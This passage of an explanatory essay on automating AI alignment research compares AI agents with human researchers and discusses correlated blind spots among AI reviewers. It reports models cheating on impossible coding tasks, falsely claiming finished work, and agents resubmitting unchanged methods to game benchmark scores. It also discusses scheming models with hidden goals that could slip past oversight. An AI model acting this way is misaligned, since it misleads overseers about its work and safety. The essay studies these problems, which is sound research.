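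| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an advantage it doesn't need | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The safety gap is the difference between the untrained model's score on a benchmark and a perfect score. If a model starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7, the method has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap they closed on each benchmark. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero. The evaluator also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics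 or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On each of these seven, the agents overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

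The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The agents could test and improve their methods, but the people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores per failure. Anthropic's summary gives the agents' share for deception as 85%, against 20% for people. But the 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages all six human proposals. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by a much smaller margin, about 20%.

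When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. This is weak evidence because they ran each version only once, but it suggests that agents can "stack", or build on each other's work, when they have a common score to improve.

Most of the proposals that took months to break had no such score. Contrast-consistent search did, and an agent could have tried thousands of misleading prompts to lower the probe's accuracy. An agent could not have used a benchmark to discover that an argument about icebergs hid a flaw neither debater could find. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public benchmarks existed. They named eliciting latent knowledge and scalable oversight, the family of methods that includes debate, as examples of work that is much harder to supervise.

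They also expected the time each attempt takes to be a problem. If a training run takes half an hour, an agent can make at most 96 attempts in 48 hours, however fast it thinks. Some failures may appear only when a system works on a task for days, and each attempt to fix one of those could take far longer than half an hour.

### Errors that nobody notices

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince developers that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AI researchers is trying to deceive anyone. The paper comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Irving and Pfau are among its authors.

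They are concerned about the final safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Some of the work behind it, such as writing a program or proving a theorem, has clear standards of success, but other parts require judgement, such as deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a much stronger one. If people consistently make the same mistakes on such questions, agents trained on their judgements will learn those mistakes.

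Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in research by AI agents may be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Some arguments about superintelligent systems may be too difficult for any person to follow, and agents may produce far more papers than people can read carefully. Finally, agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes.

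The evidence for the first reason is incomplete. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but they include only the cases that people caught.

The Anthropic study has the same limitation. Its monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 research attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the monitoring, so any trick the model doesn't recognise as cheating would be missing from the count.

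In most fields, later results expose earlier mistakes. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the institute's alignment team, gives the example of an AI trained to make money. Its developers can test it on a pretend trading account and then a real one, at a limited cost if it fails. Researchers can't test their safety work the same way, by releasing a superintelligence that might be misaligned.

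### A thousand copies of one reviewer

Shared mistakes matter most for the hope that AI could supply the missing reviewers. Let $b$ be the chance that a flaw lies in a blind spot common to every copy of a model. If it doesn't, each of $n$ copies has an independent chance $p$ of finding it. The chance that all of them miss it is

$$b + (1-b)(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 5% and $b$ at 30% (both made-up values), eight copies miss the flaw 76% of the time and eighty miss it 31% of the time. A thousand copies still miss it 30% of the time, and running them faster doesn't help. Adding a second model with equally large but unrelated blind spots would reduce that 30% to 9%.

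Models seem to differ, though not completely. *jacobian conjecture* (2026) describes a test in which language models judged a counterexample to a well-known claim about which polynomial functions can be reversed. Seven models confirmed it. Five wrongly rejected it, all by arguing that a quantity that had to be constant was not. A panel of different models would have done better than five copies of one that was wrong, but a panel of those five would have agreed on the same mistake. The test covered only one problem, so it can't be used to estimate $b$.

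The agents in the Anthropic study also converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The variety of their methods had no clear relation to their scores, perhaps because agents that repeat a good idea can still refine it. But repeating the most popular objection does not help find an unknown flaw.

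Convergence can be reduced. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently new, the winning method's novelty rating for sycophancy rose from 39 to 64 out of 100, compared with 36 for the human ideas. Developers could use a similar requirement to push AI reviewers to look in unusual places, though the model that rates novelty may have blind spots of its own.

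Shared assumptions also make combined evidence look stronger than it is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming. If the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds, ten independent papers bring it down to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 10%. That is a hundred times higher, even if nobody made a mistake in any single paper.

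A debate about the assessment might not solve this. Bowkis and colleagues think existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence, and prover-estimator debate doesn't explain how a judge could know that the evidence is independent.

### What people can check

The argument is weaker against AI systems that look for flaws than against AI systems that certify safety. If an AI reviewer produces a counterexample, people can often check it without trusting the reviewer. Carey's counterexample takes a few lines of arithmetic to verify, and Lowe's attack has six messages. But if the reviewer finds nothing, people can't tell whether the proposal is sound or the reviewer missed something.

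Checking whether a flaw matters is harder than pointing it out, and most of the delay in the earlier cases came from the checking. A thousand AI reviewers could produce thousands more warnings, but someone would still have to work out which ones are worth an experiment.

People might also respond to unreliable AI research by trusting it less. A million AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as a thousand human-written ones. That would waste a lot of work, but it would be less dangerous than false confidence. To trust the research the right amount, people need to know roughly how unreliable it is, which they won't if the errors are well hidden.

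The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between *empirical* alignment research, which people can evaluate with experiments, and *conceptual* alignment research, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith wouldn't count it as conceptual research, because measurements and mathematics could test it.

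He is fairly optimistic about automating empirical research, because people have a good record of judging ordinary science and companies have commercial reasons to make AI good at it. He is more worried about conceptual research, because philosophers and political thinkers often disagree for generations. He proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve the tools for judging conceptual research, for example by running many experiments on methods such as debate.

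By this standard, much of the work of finding flaws in alignment proposals is easy to check. Mathematical proofs establish the flaws in utility indifference and the off-switch game, and experiments established the main flaw in contrast-consistent search. Anomaly detection will remain a conceptual problem until someone can define what an explanation is.

The boundary is less clear in practice, because someone has to notice what an experiment is actually measuring. Contrast-consistent search had good accuracy on its first tests, so an agent rewarded for accuracy would have had little reason to ask whether the probe was tracking truth or something else.

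### Resolution's bet on theory

Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent, is betting that theory can make automated research more trustworthy. Irving co-founded it and is its chief scientist. The other founders include Pfau and researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment.

Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and need for computing power. It plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. The theory groups in the 2025 headcount of the field had 12 full-time staff.

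The plan is to have AI agents work on proofs and experiments together, because each method can expose false progress that the other misses. Suppose agents generate 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good, and a test passes every good idea and a tenth of the bad ones. After one test, the ten good ideas remain among 99 bad ones. A second test with the same error rate, but unrelated errors, leaves the ten good ideas and about ten bad ones. If the second test has the same errors as the first, it removes none of the remaining bad ideas.

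Resolution claims in its launch post that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but acknowledges that its theorems will describe simplified systems and that experiments could always add evidence. Such simplifications mattered for debate, where the 2018 theorem was correct but what it assumed about debaters was flawed. Resolution also plans to have a model from a different family check each model's work, which should help with shared blind spots.

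The organisation also hopes to shorten the sequence of steps. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they have time for six exchanges. People who work in the same building and talk regularly could have far more. They also risk coming to think alike, so research directors will have substantial control over their own teams' direction, culture and hiring.

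Resolution isn't confident that automation will work in time, and cites Bowkis and colleagues on the reasons. Its founders point to AI's recent progress in mathematics, including the refutation of a Paul Erdős conjecture about distances between points. But they think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems are still worse than the best human researchers at this kind of judgement. ARC's work on anomaly detection is stuck on choosing a good definition.

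Resolution's plan includes finding flaws even if no proposal succeeds. It intends to publish obstacles that show alignment is difficult, and it stayed independent of the AI companies partly because it might need to raise the alarm. Few of the earlier critics had an employer with that aim.

### No known discovery by an AI system

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public case of an AI system finding a new flaw in a published alignment proposal. There could be unrecorded cases, because researchers may use AI to check a draft and not mention it. The closest recent find, in *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, came from a person who gave their age as 14.

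AI systems can find some errors in reasoning outside alignment. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on where the reasoning goes wrong. Leading models varied in how well they criticised these solutions. But a solution to a set problem is easier to judge than a new alignment proposal, because experts already know the right answer.

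A closer test would follow Bowkis and colleagues' suggestion to give agents research problems that people solved only after the agents' training data ends. The error in the prover-estimator theorem would suit this well. Researchers could give the 2025 paper to models trained before anyone had reported the error, then count how many copies find it and how many nonexistent errors they report.
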